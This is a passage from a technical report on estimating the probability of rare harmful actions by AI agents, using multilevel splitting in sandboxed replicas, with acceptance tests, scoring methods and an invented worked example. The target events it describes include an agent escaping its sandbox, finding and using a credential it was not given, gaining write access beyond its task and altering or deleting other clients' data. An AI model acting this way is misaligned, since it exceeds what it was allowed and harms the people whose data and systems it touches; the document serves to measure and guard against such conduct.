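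ClawBench can do this because the run doesn't have to continue after the blocked request. Zhang and colleagues excluded tasks with several irreversible steps, and they don't claim that the rest of the browsing is free of side effects. The mixed design fails for splitting, which needs the run to continue. If the agent puts an item in a shopping basket and the proxy holds the request, the live site still shows an empty basket. The agent may then add the item again, give up or conclude that the site is broken, none of which it would have done in deployment. To prevent this, the proxy would have to correct the basket, the total, the delivery date and everything else on the site that depends on the basket.

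The proxy may be unable to correct some pages at all. If the agent grants itself a new permission and the proxy holds the change, the real server will refuse the next step. No copy can then pass that level, so the estimate is zero, however likely the harm is on the real service.

One published system does show held writes on later pages, but only in an application whose database the evaluator controls. *Copy-on-Write Scoring* (Roy and Hölzel, 2026) splits each table of a PostgreSQL database into the production data and a separate table for the agent's changes. The application reads from a combined view, so the agent sees its own edits later while the production data stays the same. Adding the mechanism to Plane, an open-source project manager, took about 250 lines of code. The mechanism also records changes that the task didn't call for, such as 47 rows that an agent wrote in one session.

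This partly answers an objection in *CoAgent* (2026), which says that production databases cannot be forked. The evaluator only needs to fork the agent's changes to the database. Roy and Hölzel start each session without any changes, but an evaluator could fork a session by copying its rows under a new session number. The production data would have to stay frozen while the copies run, and the mechanism doesn't hold back emails or requests to other services.

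No published system appears to do the same for third-party websites. The closest is Williams and colleagues' tool simulator, which can read live services and generate the rest. Its input includes the history, so it can in principle account for earlier held changes, but their realism test doesn't check this separately.

Reading can also cause harm. Opening a link can confirm a subscription or use up a one-time login, and an agent can leak a password by putting it in the address of a page it requests. The mixed design is reasonable for early levels, where the agent mostly looks things up, but the evaluator should switch to a closed replica before the first level where the agent could do damage.

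### Acceptance tests

A replica should pass three tests before the evaluator runs any estimate in it.

To check that copies do not interact, the evaluator forks two copies from one state. A script makes every kind of change in the first copy, putting a unique marker in each, and a second script searches for those markers in everything the other copy can read. If the design is like that of OSWorld 2.0, the evaluator should also send a request from one copy with the other's cookie, since an agent with access to its browser's settings could do the same. Copies can also affect each other by sharing computing power, so the evaluator should compare error rates and response times when one copy runs alone and when a hundred run together.

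A statistical check can detect dependence between copies that the markers miss. In the refund example, the number of successes in a set of ten copies has a variance of about 0.03 when the copies share an account, compared with 2.1 when they are independent.

**The same state gives the same distribution of responses.** The evaluator sends the same action to many restored copies of a state and to many uninterrupted runs that reached that state. In a deterministic replica, the responses should be identical apart from timestamps and serial numbers. If responses are random, their frequencies should match. About 200 responses from each group give an 80% chance of detecting a response whose frequency doubles from 10% to 20%. The evaluator should repeat the test an hour later and with copies of copies, because small errors can build up over six levels. If a response that should be random is the same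 in every copy, the copies probably share a seed.

**The replica should have no path to real systems.** The network should block everything except the replica's own addresses, and the replica should contain no real keys. Scripts and a capable agent instructed to escape should then both try to get out through web requests, name lookups, email and package installers. The agent also shouldn't be able to reach the evaluator's own files. Li and colleagues list multi-step attempts to get around the sandbox among the recurring unsafe behaviours in ClawsBench, and they run the agent with restricted rights so that it can't read the answers or the starting data.

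Trial runs alone can't establish that a replica is closed. Even if none of 5,400 trial copies gets out, the true escape rate could be as high as 0.06%, which would mean about 18 escapes in 32,400 runs. Copies at the later levels may also be more likely to try to escape, because splitting selects runs in which the agent was already looking for ways around a restriction.

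## Scoring partial progress toward harm

In a replica that allows copying, the evaluator still has to decide which runs deserve copies. The ideal guide is the continuation probability h(s), the chance that a run now in state s will still end in the harmful event. At the start of a run it equals p, and at the end it is either 1 or 0. In between, it is the average of its own values one step later:

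$$h(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\,h(s')$$

where P(s′|s) is the probability that the next state is s′. In the database example, h rises tenfold at each stage, from one in a million at the start to one in ten when the agent has drafted the delete command. Splitting only needs the states in the right order, so the stage number from 0 to 6 works just as well there as h itself.

*On a New Class of Score Functions to Estimate Tail Probabilities* (Bréhier and Lelièvre, 2018) describes this score as optimal but unknown in practice, since its value at the starting state is the probability being estimated. Estimating h by brute force is also hard early in a run. When an agent has only encountered the permission error, h is one in 100,000, and measuring it to within 10% takes about ten million continuations. Once the agent has drafted the command, 900 are enough. So an evaluator can test a score directly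 near the harm but has to rely on indirect evidence near the start.

For an agent, h also depends on things outside its transcript. Two runs may have identical transcripts even if an administrator has revoked the key in only one of them. In a replica, the evaluator can look up the key's status and include it in the score. This is legitimate even though the agent can't see the status, because the score is used only to choose which runs to copy and doesn't affect what the agent does.

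### What a poor score costs

A poor score can't bias a properly weighted estimate. A run with weight w and probability h of ending in harm contributes wh to the estimate on average. Splitting it into n exact copies, each with weight w/n, leaves that average unchanged, whatever the score was. This requires that the score use only what has happened so far and that the copies be exact, because an inexact copy would have a different h.

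An evaluator who abandons low-scoring runs to save computing time omits from the estimate any harm they might have led to. Continuing a random one in ten of them, each with ten times its original weight, saves nearly as much time and keeps the estimate correct on average.

A poor score makes the estimate less precise. Liu and colleagues derive how much precision is lost in their weighted ensemble of N partly written responses. At each checkpoint, their method allocates about the same number of copies to every group that contains responses, regardless of the group's weight. It draws these copies from the group's responses in proportion to their weights.

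For large N, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{checkpoints}}\;\sum_{\text{groups}} \frac{\pi^2}{\alpha}\,(U+V)$$

Here π is the probability that an ordinary run falls into a given group at a given checkpoint, and α is the share of the copies that the group receives. U measures how much a run's continuation probability varies by chance before the next checkpoint, averaged over the group, so the U terms are the uncertainty from continuing the runs. V is the variance of the continuation probability among the runs in the group, so the V terms are the uncertainty from choosing which runs to copy. The start of the runs counts as a checkpoint with a single group, where π and α are 1 and V is zero. The formula assumes that the evaluator fixed the groups in advance, so it is only a guide for groups formed from the data.

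Suppose 1% of runs hold a production key at the only checkpoint, and each of these has a continuation probability of 0.001. The other runs can't cause harm, so p is one in 100,000. The evaluator divides the runs into two groups and gives each group half of the copies.

| How the evaluator groups the runs | Efficiency compared with crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|
| The 1% with a key, and the rest | 48 times |
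| Two random halves | 1.0 times |
| A different 1%, unrelated to the key, and the rest | 0.5 times |

Splitting on a score that separates out the wrong runs is worse than using no score. In the last row, nearly all the runs with a key are in the large group, which receives only half the copies. With ten groups, nine of them small and irrelevant, the efficiency would fall to about 0.1.

The score only has to separate prefixes whose prospects differ, as Liu and colleagues point out. It doesn't have to predict h accurately, because V is zero whenever the runs within each group have equal prospects.

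### The weighted ensemble experiment

Liu and colleagues tested their algorithm on a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. The prompt was about a girl who tries to open an old cabinet, and the rare event was a toxic continuation, as rated by a separate classifier. They estimated its probability at 1.24 in 100,000 from 1,048,576 ordinary responses. They then ran each version of the algorithm with 40 random seeds, using 14,336 samples per estimate.

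The experiment compared several ways of grouping the unfinished stories. One used the classifier's score throughout. Others first grouped stories by how similar the story model's internal activations were, then switched to the classifier's score at the eighth checkpoint. A control grouped the stories at random.

| Grouping | Mean estimate, per 100,000 | Standard deviation between repetitions, per 100,000 | Repetitions that returned zero | Efficiency compared with crude Monte Carlo |
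|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (crude Monte Carlo, calculated) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| Random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91.2% | 0.18 |
| Classifier score only | 1.86 | 4.79 | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| Activations of the latest token in layer 3, then classifier | 1.19 | 2.93 | 8.8% | 1.01 |
| The same, combined with the final layer, then classifier | 1.25 | 2.07 | 5.9% | 2.02 |
| Average activations in layer 4, then classifier | 1.29 | 2.00 | 2.9% | 2.16 |

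With the classifier score alone, 97.3% of the final samples were toxic, but the estimate was still less precise than crude Monte Carlo's. Liu and colleagues explain that a classifier rates how toxic the text already is, so before any toxic text appears, it can't tell which stories will become toxic. The table above suggests a second reason. Most stories, with most of the total weight, stay in the harmless-looking groups, but equal allocation gives these groups few copies, so a copy that turns toxic late adds a large weight to the estimate. Activations helped because they can show where a response is heading before the text does.

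Random grouping does worse here than in the two-group example because the algorithm repeats it at many checkpoints, and each time may discard a story that has already turned toxic or is about to.

The results are less clear than they look in the efficiency column. The reference value comes from only about 13 toxic responses, so it has a relative error of about 28%. The averages over 40 repetitions are also uncertain by about 0.8 per 100,000 for the classifier version and 0.3 for the best version, so the differences between the mean estimates are mostly noise. The standard deviations are more informative, but a few large values can dominate them, and the best version is one of many combinations of layers and switching points. The zero rates also look odd, because 91.2% of 40 isn't a whole number, although 91.2% does match 31 out of 34.

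Even the best version falls far short of ideal splitting. Its estimates have a standard deviation of 1.6 times the true value, so reducing the error to 10% would take about 3.7 million samples. With an ideal score, the calculation for a probability of one in 100,000 gave 22,500 samples. The best version's main practical benefit so far is that it seldom returns zero, while crude Monte Carlo with the same budget would return zero about five times out of six. Two methods that alter the model and reweight its output would score 0.47 and 0.62 on the same measure of efficiency.

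The same study tested Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests, with 1,024 samples per estimate and five repetitions. Combining activations with the judge score again gave estimates closer to the reference than using the judge score alone. But the events in the main comparison had probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%. For disinformation, the combined version had a standard deviation of 0.52 percentage points, no better than the 0.50 expected from crude Monte Carlo.

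### Sources of a practical score

**Hand-written milestones** are the natural starting point for an agent in a replica. A short program can check whether the agent has hit the permission error, obtained a key or connected to production, and it gives the same result every time. Milestones are also easy to inspect, but they cover only the routes someone thought of, and runs at the same milestone can differ widely in how likely they are to end in harm.

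**A language-model judge** can detect an unplanned route to harm from the transcript, such as an agent writing a clean-up script that would also delete the database. It can also give finer scores than a list of milestones. The evaluator should ask the judge how likely the run is to end in harm, not how harmful it looks so far, though nobody seems to have tested how much this wording helps with agents. Each score takes a model call, so scoring every action of a 50-step run may take almost as much compute as running the agent.

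Activations may give an earlier warning, but reading them requires access to the model's internals. For closed models, Liu and colleagues suggest using the judge score alone or grouping prefixes with a separate text-embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They haven't evaluated the second option. Their evidence comes from single responses, whereas an agent's activations at step 40 reflect a long transcript full of web pages and error messages.

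SCARCE, a method by Wang and colleagues, uses activations from the judge instead of the tested model, so it could score a closed agent's transcripts. It feeds each response to Llama-Guard-3-8B, an open safety classifier, and averages the activations in the classifier's last layer. A small network compresses the resulting 4,096 numbers to 64, and the score is the response's position along the direction in which these vary most.

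SCARCE doesn't estimate the probability of a jailbreak T directly. It uses subset simulation to estimate the probability of a substitute event A, which occurs when the score exceeds a threshold, and then converts the result:

$$P(T) = P(A)\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}}$$

Precision is the share of runs scoring above a threshold that are real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of jailbreaks that score above it. Suppose one run in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, with a precision of 10% and a recall of 50%. The probability of a jailbreak is then 1/10,000 × 0.1 / 0.5, or one in 50,000. If the true recall is only 5%, the probability is one in 5,000.

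In their jailbreak test, Wang and colleagues report a mean error of 2.6%. The reference probabilities came from a corpus of 40,320 records and were uncertain by 27.9% on average, so the result shows only that the estimates agree with the reference to within that uncertainty. Attackers succeeded in 5% to 25% of attempts, so jailbreaks weren't rare among them. The overall probability was small because the test assumed that as few as one user in 1,000 was an attacker.

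The conversion needs labelled data that already contains a fair sample of the harmful event, which an agent evaluator probably won't have. This is because, by Bayes' rule, precision divided by recall equals the number of jailbreaks in the labelled data divided by the number of A cases. If the calibration data and the reference come from the same corpus, as the description suggests, some of the agreement is due to that overlap. The calibration also depends on the type of attack. When Wang and colleagues moved to a different attack style, the score carried over, but the old calibration gave an error of about 42%. Refitting it reduced the error to 2.93%.

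An agent evaluator can avoid the conversion by using the learned score only to allocate copies and checking the database to determine whether harm occurred. If the score works poorly for a new kind of task, the estimate becomes noisier, but this doesn't add a calibration error.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* presents GA-AMLS, which addresses a more specialised problem. It splits on activations to estimate how often a chosen word becomes the model's top choice, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method moves the activations in small random steps, guided by a fitted description of which activations are typical, and its estimates are unbiased only to the extent that this description is accurate. It is also hard to apply to agents, because a modified activation may not correspond to any transcript the agent could produce, which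 would leave the environment with nothing to respond to.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) scores only the finished response. Its method, RareTrap, turns a random vector into a prompt, sends it to the model and measures the length or repetitiveness of the answer. It then makes small changes to the vectors that produced the most extreme answers. Because every evaluation starts from a new prompt, RareTrap never has to save a partly finished response. The paper applies it to ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations.

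That approach suits harms that come in degrees. In a replica, an evaluator could score finished runs by how much money the agent spent or how many records it deleted. It is less helpful for a password leak, which either happens or doesn't. A budget of 200 evaluations also gives only a rough estimate. Split into two levels of 100, each with a pass rate of 0.1, it would have a relative error of about 42% even under ideal conditions. The prompts are also strings of words chosen through another model's vocabulary, so Eshra and colleagues warn against reading the probabilities as deployment rates.

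The best score for an agent probably combines milestones defined in code, a judge to rank runs that have reached the same milestone, and activations for the early steps if they are available. The evaluator can switch from one score to another at a checkpoint without biasing the estimate.

### Harm that skips the levels

Stories and jailbreak attempts change gradually, but an agent can go from harmless work to irreversible damage in one command. Suppose the clean-up agent can reach the deletion through four stages, each with probability 0.1. This staged route has a probability of one in 10,000. In one run in 1,000, however, the agent misreads a path and deletes the database with its first command. The true probability of deletion is then

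$$p = 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011$$

An estimator that requires a run to pass every level in order gives 0.0001, which is too low by a factor of eleven. More runs make this estimate look more certain but do not correct it. In their milestone study, Højmark and colleagues found the same kind of error when agents reached the right final answer by other paths.

The remedy is to give every harmful outcome a score above the top level, however the agent got there. Bréhier and Lelièvre say their unbiased estimator requires only this of the score. A run that immediately deletes the database then counts as having passed all four levels. The pass rates become 0.101, 0.109, 0.182 and 0.55, and their product is 0.0011.

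In a weighted example, an evaluator starts 10,000 runs, each with weight 1/10,000. About ten of them delete the database immediately, which adds 0.001 to the estimate. The evaluator splits the runs that reach the first stage into 10,000 copies, does the same at each later stage, and ends up with about 1,000 deletions by this staged route. Each of these has weight 1/10,000,000, so together they add 0.0001. The direct route therefore accounts for about 1% of the observed deletions but 91% of the estimated probability. An evaluator who reads a random sample of the harmful transcripts could easily conclude that the direct route hardly matters.

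Weighting removes the bias but doesn't make the direct route easier to measure. With only ten direct deletions, the estimate has a relative error of about 29%. Reducing the error to 10% takes about 83,000 starting runs, compared with 91,000 for crude Monte Carlo. In general, if a share f of the harm comes straight from ordinary-looking runs, splitting can be at most about 1/f times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo. Splitting within the text of the agent's turn can help, because even a command that is a single action takes many words to write.

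A second route that the score doesn't track causes similar trouble. Suppose two routes to harm each have a probability of one in a million. The score rises along the first but doesn't change along the second until the harm happens. If an estimate starts with 10,000 runs, the second route appears in about one estimate in 100. That estimate is about 50 times too high, and the other 99 are about half the true probability. The estimates are still correct on average. Grouping runs by route as well as by stage keeps some copies on each known route, so they don't all end up on the one that is easiest to score.

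Progress can also reverse. Suppose a run counts as harmful if the database is still missing when the run ends, and the score is the share of its records that are missing. If every copied run deletes the database and then restores it from a backup, all the runs reach the top level but none counts as harmful, so the estimate is zero. Bréhier and Lelièvre describe this failure for random processes judged by their value at a fixed final time. They avoid it with scores that depend on time as well as the current value, and that reach their maximum only if the event occurs. An agent's score should likewise depend on how many actions remain. Deleting the database should score higher on the last action than with 30 actions left, when the agent still has time to notice and restore it.

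Finally, a judge may score the same transcript differently on different occasions. Suppose it wrongly rates a harmless step above the first level 2% of the time, independently at each step. Over 50 steps, 64% of harmless runs will cross the level at least once. These false crossings waste copies but don't bias the estimate, as long as the evaluator scores each prefix once and stores the result.

The estimate is biased if the judge that scores progress is also used to decide whether the harm happened. If it wrongly reports harm in one run in 10,000 and the true probability is one in a million, the estimate will be about 100 times too high. Splitting will also produce many of these false alarms, because it copies the runs that the judge rates most dangerous. The final check for harm should therefore use the records in the replica wherever possible.

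### Designing and testing a score

When the target event is too rare to measure, an evaluator can instead check the score against a related event that happens perhaps once in 100 runs. For the clean-up agent, this could be deleting a test database without permission. The related event should share as many stages as possible with the real target, especially the early ones, where the score is hardest to check.

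1. Write the check for harm first, as code that reads the replica's records. Then list every route to the harm, including any that take one action.

2. Collect about 10,000 complete runs by crude Monte Carlo. At a rate of one in 100, they contain about 100 harmful runs and give a reference value with a relative error of about 10%.

3. Compute every candidate score on the saved transcripts, at the same checkpoints and without looking at what came later. For each group of runs with similar scores, calculate the share that ended in the event. A useful score gives groups with very different shares. Choose the score on half of the runs and confirm the choice on the other half.

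4. Test whether runs in the same group really have similar prospects. Take 50 saved states from one group and continue each 20 times. If the average success rate is 0.1, chance alone makes the 50 results vary with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A larger spread means that the group mixes promising and unpromising runs, and that the variance term V will be large.

5. Run the full splitting estimate at least 20 times with the best score, and again with a quite different one. Both sets should agree with the reference, and their confidence intervals should overlap, a check that Bréhier and Lelièvre recommend. Compare the spread with that of crude Monte Carlo for the same total cost, including the judge.

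6. Read the transcripts of the harmful runs from step 2 that had low scores until the end. They show which routes the score misses. If 30 of the 100 runs are of this kind, splitting can be at most about three times as efficient as crude Monte Carlo until someone finds an earlier sign of them.

When there are too few harmful examples for step 3, Wang and colleagues instead look for a score that seldom gives harmless cases the values typical of harmful ones. They measure this with a directional form of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Its ranking of six families of scores agreed well with their actual errors (rank correlation 0.83). But they tried 14 measures on the same six families, and they call the evidence preliminary. The measure also needs some labelled failures.

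Comparing scores in step 5 requires a decision about how bad a zero is. An error measured on a logarithmic scale is infinite when the estimate is zero, so one unlucky repetition would rule out any method. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a loss that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate r, it is

$$\int_q^{r} \frac{t-q}{(t+\varepsilon)^{a}}\,dt$$

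where ε is a small positive number. Values of a above 1.5 penalise an underestimate more heavily than an overestimate by the same factor. The choice can change the winner. In tests on models with one to four layers, GA-AMLS often did best when both kinds of error counted about equally, while a competing method that tended to overestimate could win when underestimates counted for much more. A safety evaluator will usually want the second setting and should fix it before seeing the results.

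A score that passes on the test database can still fail on production. The agent may treat a production warning differently, or the last stages may depend on permissions that the test database lacks. The evaluator should therefore approach the real target through intermediate levels, such as an unauthorised connection to production and then a drafted delete command, and repeat step 4 at each new level. The score must stay fixed during the final estimate, because changing it until the answer looks reasonable would bias the estimate toward what the evaluator expects.

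Evaluators should also save every run with its weight, including the harmless ones, so that they can recount the runs if someone later decides that overwriting the database counts as harm too. Liu and colleagues prove that such a recount is unbiased. In one of their tests, they widened the definition of a toxic story until its probability rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Estimates from the versions that began with activations stayed within about 2% of the new reference value, while those from the two methods that had altered the model to produce the original event were about 60% off. A recount works only if the runs continued past the newly defined harm or recorded it when it happened, so an evaluator who stops each run at the first harmful action should log everything that led up to it.

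## Running the estimate in a replica: a worked example

This example is hypothetical, and all its counts are invented. An accounting service keeps the supplier records of many client companies in one database. One client asks an office agent to merge its duplicate supplier records, and the harmful event is a change to another company's record. The evaluator's replica of the service has passed the acceptance tests, and the evaluator has a score that runs from 0 to 4.

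The evaluator writes down the tasks, model and settings before the first run, because a probability per run means little without them. Each starting run uses one of 200 merge requests, chosen at random, and its copies keep that request. The model version, system prompt, tools, sampling temperature and a limit of 60 actions stay the same throughout. If the provider updates the model after the second level, the evaluator has to start again, because multiplying pass rates from two different models doesn't give the probability for either.

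The event must be defined so that every finished run gets a yes-or-no answer, which is also how Yang and colleagues define an agent failure. Here a database query checks whether the agent altered any row that carries another company's number. The evaluator also settles borderline cases in advance, because someone who decides them after seeing 200 harmful transcripts is likely to find reasons to excuse some. A change that the agent later reverses counts, but only reading another company's record doesn't.

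The evaluator then starts 1,000 runs at each level.

| Level | Runs that reach it, of 1,000 | Pass rate | Contribution to squared relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a credential it was not given | 120 | 0.12 | 0.0073 |
| Logs in with it | 80 | 0.08 | 0.0115 |
| Gains write access outside the task | 50 | 0.05 | 0.0190 |
| Changes another company's records | 200 | 0.20 | 0.0040 |

$$\hat p = 0.12 \times 0.08 \times 0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.000096$$

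The estimate is 9.6 in 100,000. The last column adds up to 0.042, which gives an idealised relative error of about 20%. Crude Monte Carlo with the same 4,000 runs would produce 0.4 harmful events on average, and would need about 249,000 runs to reach the same error.

### Choosing the levels and the number of runs

How many levels to use depends on how rare the event is. If the evaluator could make all levels equally hard, 4,000 runs would give these idealised errors for an event of 9.6 in 100,000:

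| Levels | Runs per level | Pass rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (crude Monte Carlo) | 4,000 | 0.0096% | 161% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.0% | 32% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 9.9% | 19% |
| 8 | 500 | 31% | 19% |

Going from four levels to eight gains almost nothing, and every extra level adds a place where a restored copy may differ from the original. The four levels in the example also match steps that the replica's logs record exactly.

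A score with five values leaves nothing to adapt, so the evaluator has no reason to let the algorithm choose the levels as it runs. Cérou and Guyader prove that, for large samples, choosing levels this way is as precise as fixing them in the best possible places, but their proof assumes a score that varies continuously. A pilot of perhaps 200 runs per level is enough to show whether any level is far too hard. The evaluator then leaves the pilot runs out of the final estimate.

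The pilot also helps to divide the runs between levels. Lee and Whiteley (2015), in *Variance estimation in the particle filter*, apply a classical rule from survey sampling to particle filters, which track a hidden quantity by copying promising simulations and dropping others. Each stage gets runs in proportion to the square root of the variance it contributes per run. If all survivors of a level are alike, this means

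$$N_k \propto \sqrt{\frac{1-p_k}{p_k}}$$

For the supplier example, the rule gives 870, 1,090, 1,400 and 640 runs. This lowers the idealised error from 20.5% to 19.7%, which hardly justifies the extra work. Lee and Whiteley also found a modest gain on ordinary data, but the variance fell by a factor of around 40 on data with one extreme observation. Giving every level the same number of runs is therefore a sensible default unless the pilot shows that one level is much harder than the rest.

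### Saving, drawing and counting

The evaluator saves a run once the action that first brings it to a level is complete. A run reaches the first level when a tool response containing the credential enters the agent's context. Choosing the most promising moment from a finished run would be wrong, because that choice uses information about what happened next.

Small deviations from such rules can make the adaptive version's estimates very inaccurate. Bréhier and colleagues tested two faulty variants on a simulated particle whose chance of reaching a barrier was 1.2 in 10 billion. One variant replaced only the planned number of runs when several tied for the lowest score, and its average estimate was almost 100 times too low. The other also let copies start from the tied runs, which had reached the level but not passed it, and its average estimate was half the true value.

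To start the next level, the evaluator draws 1,000 parents uniformly at random, with replacement, from the saved states of the 120 runs that found a credential. Each survivor gets about eight copies on average, though some get four and others thirteen. If the evaluator favoured the transcripts that look most alarming, it would have to correct the weights. It can reduce the chance variation by giving nine copies to 40 randomly chosen survivors and eight to the other 80, but the lineage formula below assumes independent draws.

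A run may also skip levels, for example if the agent mistypes a supplier number and the ordinary merge tool accepts it. The evaluator sets such a run aside as finished, adds its weight to the estimate, and draws parents only from the unfinished survivors. The weight depends on the stage in which the change happens:

| Stage of the harmful change | Added to the estimate by one run, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
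| Before finding a credential | 100 |
| After finding a credential | 12 |
| After logging in | 0.96 |
| After gaining write access | 0.048 |

The 200 events at the last level add up to 9.6. One mistyped number among the 1,000 starting runs would have added ten times as much. No run skipped a level in this example.

### Two hundred events from one early run

The 20% error assumes that all survivors of a level have similar prospects. Suppose instead that 119 of the 120 credentials belong to ordinary clerks, and one belongs to an administrator who can open every company's records. The evaluator makes eight copies of the run that found the administrator's credential, and all eight log in. They are a tenth of the 80 survivors, so they produce about 100 copies at the next level, of which 40 gain write access. Those 40 are four-fifths of the 50 survivors, so they produce 800 copies, of which 170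 change another company's records.

So 170 of the 200 final events descend from one starting run, and the other 30 come from ten starting runs, three from each. The pass rates in the first table are the same as before, so they would not alert the evaluator to this. But if the agent in the run that produced 170 events had opened a different folder at the beginning, the estimate would have been about 1.4 in 100,000.

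Lee and Whiteley show how to estimate the error from these family trees, without any further runs. The evaluator numbers the starting runs and passes each number on to every copy. With N runs at each of K levels, and with f_i the share of final events that descend from starting run i, their formula becomes

$$(\text{relative error})^2 \approx 1-\left(\frac{N}{N-1}\right)^{K}\left(1-\sum_i f_i^2\right)$$

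In the example, the sum of squared shares is 0.725 and the relative error is about 85%. The inverse of that sum, 1.4, is a rough count of the independent lineages behind the 200 events. Some shared ancestry is unavoidable, so even if all survivors were alike, the sum would be about 0.046, which corresponds to 22 equal lineages and an error of 20%.

Lee and Whiteley's proof of the formula doesn't cover pass-or-fail levels, because it assumes that every run has at least a small chance of being copied, and a failed run has none. *Variance Estimation in Adaptive Sequential Monte Carlo* (Du and Guyader, 2019) extends the proof to methods that tune themselves as they go. Du and Guyader expect the same estimate to work for adaptive splitting but haven't proved it, because the abrupt selection at each level breaks their assumptions too.

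The formula also can't give an error above 100%. It gives exactly 100% if all final events descend from one starting run, even if the true error is 300%. *Adaptive online variance estimation in particle filters* (2022) points out that this kind of estimate is already inaccurate when only a few distinct ancestors remain. So if the estimated error is 85%, the true error could be much larger.

The failure is more deceptive for questions about the harmful runs themselves, such as what share of them changed a supplier's bank details. With only one ancestor left, the variance estimate for that share is zero. *Numerically stable online estimation of variance in particle filters* (2017) describes this flaw in an earlier estimator of this type and proposes tracing ancestors back only a limited number of steps. That makes sense if a simulation's distant past soon stops affecting it, but an agent with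 an administrator's credential keeps it until the end of the run. Tracing the supplier runs back only to the last level would hide the chance event that produced the estimate.

### Why a typical estimate is too low

A splitting estimate can't be negative, but it can be many times the true value. For the average to be right, many estimates below the true value have to balance the few that are far above it. The more the estimates vary, the further a typical one falls below the true value.

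Bréhier and colleagues give a case where this is easy to calculate. When the event is extremely rare relative to the number of runs, the distribution of the estimate approaches a log-normal, even with the ideal score. The median estimate is then 1/√(1+r²) times the true value, where r is the relative error.

| Relative error | Median estimate, as a share of the truth | Chance that one estimate is too low |
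|---|---|---|
| 20% | 98% | 54% |
| 85% | 76% | 64% |
| 300% | 32% | 78% |

The same team's experiments show how much worse the estimates can get with a poor score. A simulated particle could travel between two wells through an upper or a lower channel. The total probability was about 6 in 100 billion, and about three quarters of it came from the upper channel. The team used the particle's horizontal position as the score and repeated the procedure six million times, with 100 runs each time. In about 99% of the repetitions that found the event at all, every successful run had used the lower channel, and the average estimate was about a third of the true value. In four out of 10,000, every successful run had used the upper channel, and the average estimate was more than 2,000 times the true value.

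Someone who ran 100 such repetitions would have about a 96% chance of seeing none of the huge estimates. The remaining estimates would agree reasonably well with one another but cluster around the wrong number.

An administrator's credential that turns up in one starting run in 10,000 would have a similar effect in the supplier example. The true probability would be about 2.3 in 100,000, but roughly nine estimates in ten would be close to 1.4 in 100,000, and the rest would be close to 10 in 100,000.

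### Repeating the whole procedure

The most direct check is to repeat everything from the first level with new starting runs. Du and Guyader call this the natural approach but say it usually takes too much computation, because running the algorithm even once can take a long time. For agents, the extra computation is easier to accept than a wrong error bar, and the repeats can run in parallel. Bréhier and colleagues recommend many repeats with few runs each over a few repeats with many runs, since each repeat's estimate is correct on average however many runs it uses.

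Suppose that the evaluator carries out ten repeats, including the original one, and gets these estimates per 100,000:

9.6, 1.2, 1.7, 0.9, 8.1, 11.4, 1.5, 20.3, 7.2, 10.8

The mean is 7.3 and the standard deviation is 6.2, or 85% of the mean. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of ten gives a standard error of 2.0, so the combined estimate has a relative error of about 27%. The idealised formula would have given 6.5%. In the four repeats with estimates below 2, no starting run found the administrator's credential.

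Splitting still helps, but less than in the first calculation. Crude Monte Carlo with 40,000 runs would produce about three events on average and have a relative error of about 59%. Splitting therefore matches the precision of nearly five times as many ordinary runs, compared with a factor of 62 from the idealised figures of 4,000 and 249,000.

The evaluator should report the mean rather than the median, along with all ten values. If the administrator's credential turns up in one starting run in 1,000, as it did in the original estimate, the true probability is about 10 in 100,000. The mean of 7.3 in 100,000 is within the expected error of that figure. If the credential were rarer, the median would reflect only the clerks' route.

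Estimates of zero belong in the report and in the average. In the channel experiment, the score based on distance from the starting point gave zero in 38% of repetitions, and leaving those out would have inflated the average by a factor of 1.6. But the share of zeros is a poor measure of a score's quality. The worse score, horizontal position, gave zero in only 8% of repetitions, but its estimates fluctuated far more. The classifier score that Liu and colleagues tested had the same weakness.

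The lineage figures are also worth combining across repeats. The evaluator multiplies each repeat's squared relative error by the square of that repeat's estimate, which gives Lee and Whiteley's variance estimate in the form that is correct on average, and then averages the results. The square root of that average should be close to the observed standard deviation of 6.2. A much smaller value would suggest that the repeats differed in ways the family trees don't record, for example because a replica's data changed overnight.

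### Comparing an earlier level with ordinary runs

Repeating the estimate can't reveal an error that all the repeats share. If every restored copy loses a warning message that the original agent had seen, all ten estimates will be wrong in the same direction. Comparing restored copies with uninterrupted runs, as suggested for replay and undo, can reveal such an error.

The ten repeats contain 10,000 starting runs, of which about 1,200 find a credential. If these 1,200 originals continue after the evaluator has saved them, and the pass rate is 0.08, about 96 of them should log in, compared with about 800 of the 10,000 copies. Chance alone would seldom make the two rates differ by more than about 20%.

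Only about five of the 10,000 ordinary runs would gain write access, and probably at most one would change another company's records. Bréhier and colleagues faced the same limit even though their simulations took much less computation. They confirmed their method against 600 million direct simulations where the event was common enough, but they could not get a reliable direct value for their rarest single-route case.

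Another check is to repeat the estimate with a different score, as in the test on a more common event, but this can take a great many repetitions. In the hardest version of the channel problem, the intervals from three scores still didn't overlap after six million repetitions.

### When to stop

Lee and Whiteley propose a careful way to keep adding runs until the estimated error is small enough. They double the number of runs until the lineage-based variance falls below a threshold, then make a fresh estimate with that number of runs and report only the fresh one. In their tests, this kept the actual variance close to the threshold.

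In the supplier example, the rule would go wrong. A repeat that misses the administrator's credential has an estimate near 1.4 in 100,000 and an apparent error of about 34%, while one that finds it once has an apparent error of about 85%. With a threshold of 40%, the evaluator would stop immediately in about 37% of cases, because the main route to harm hadn't appeared. The fresh estimate would still be correct on average, but its error would be 85% instead of 40%. An evaluator who skipped the fresh estimate and reported the result that triggered the stop would report a number about seven times too low.

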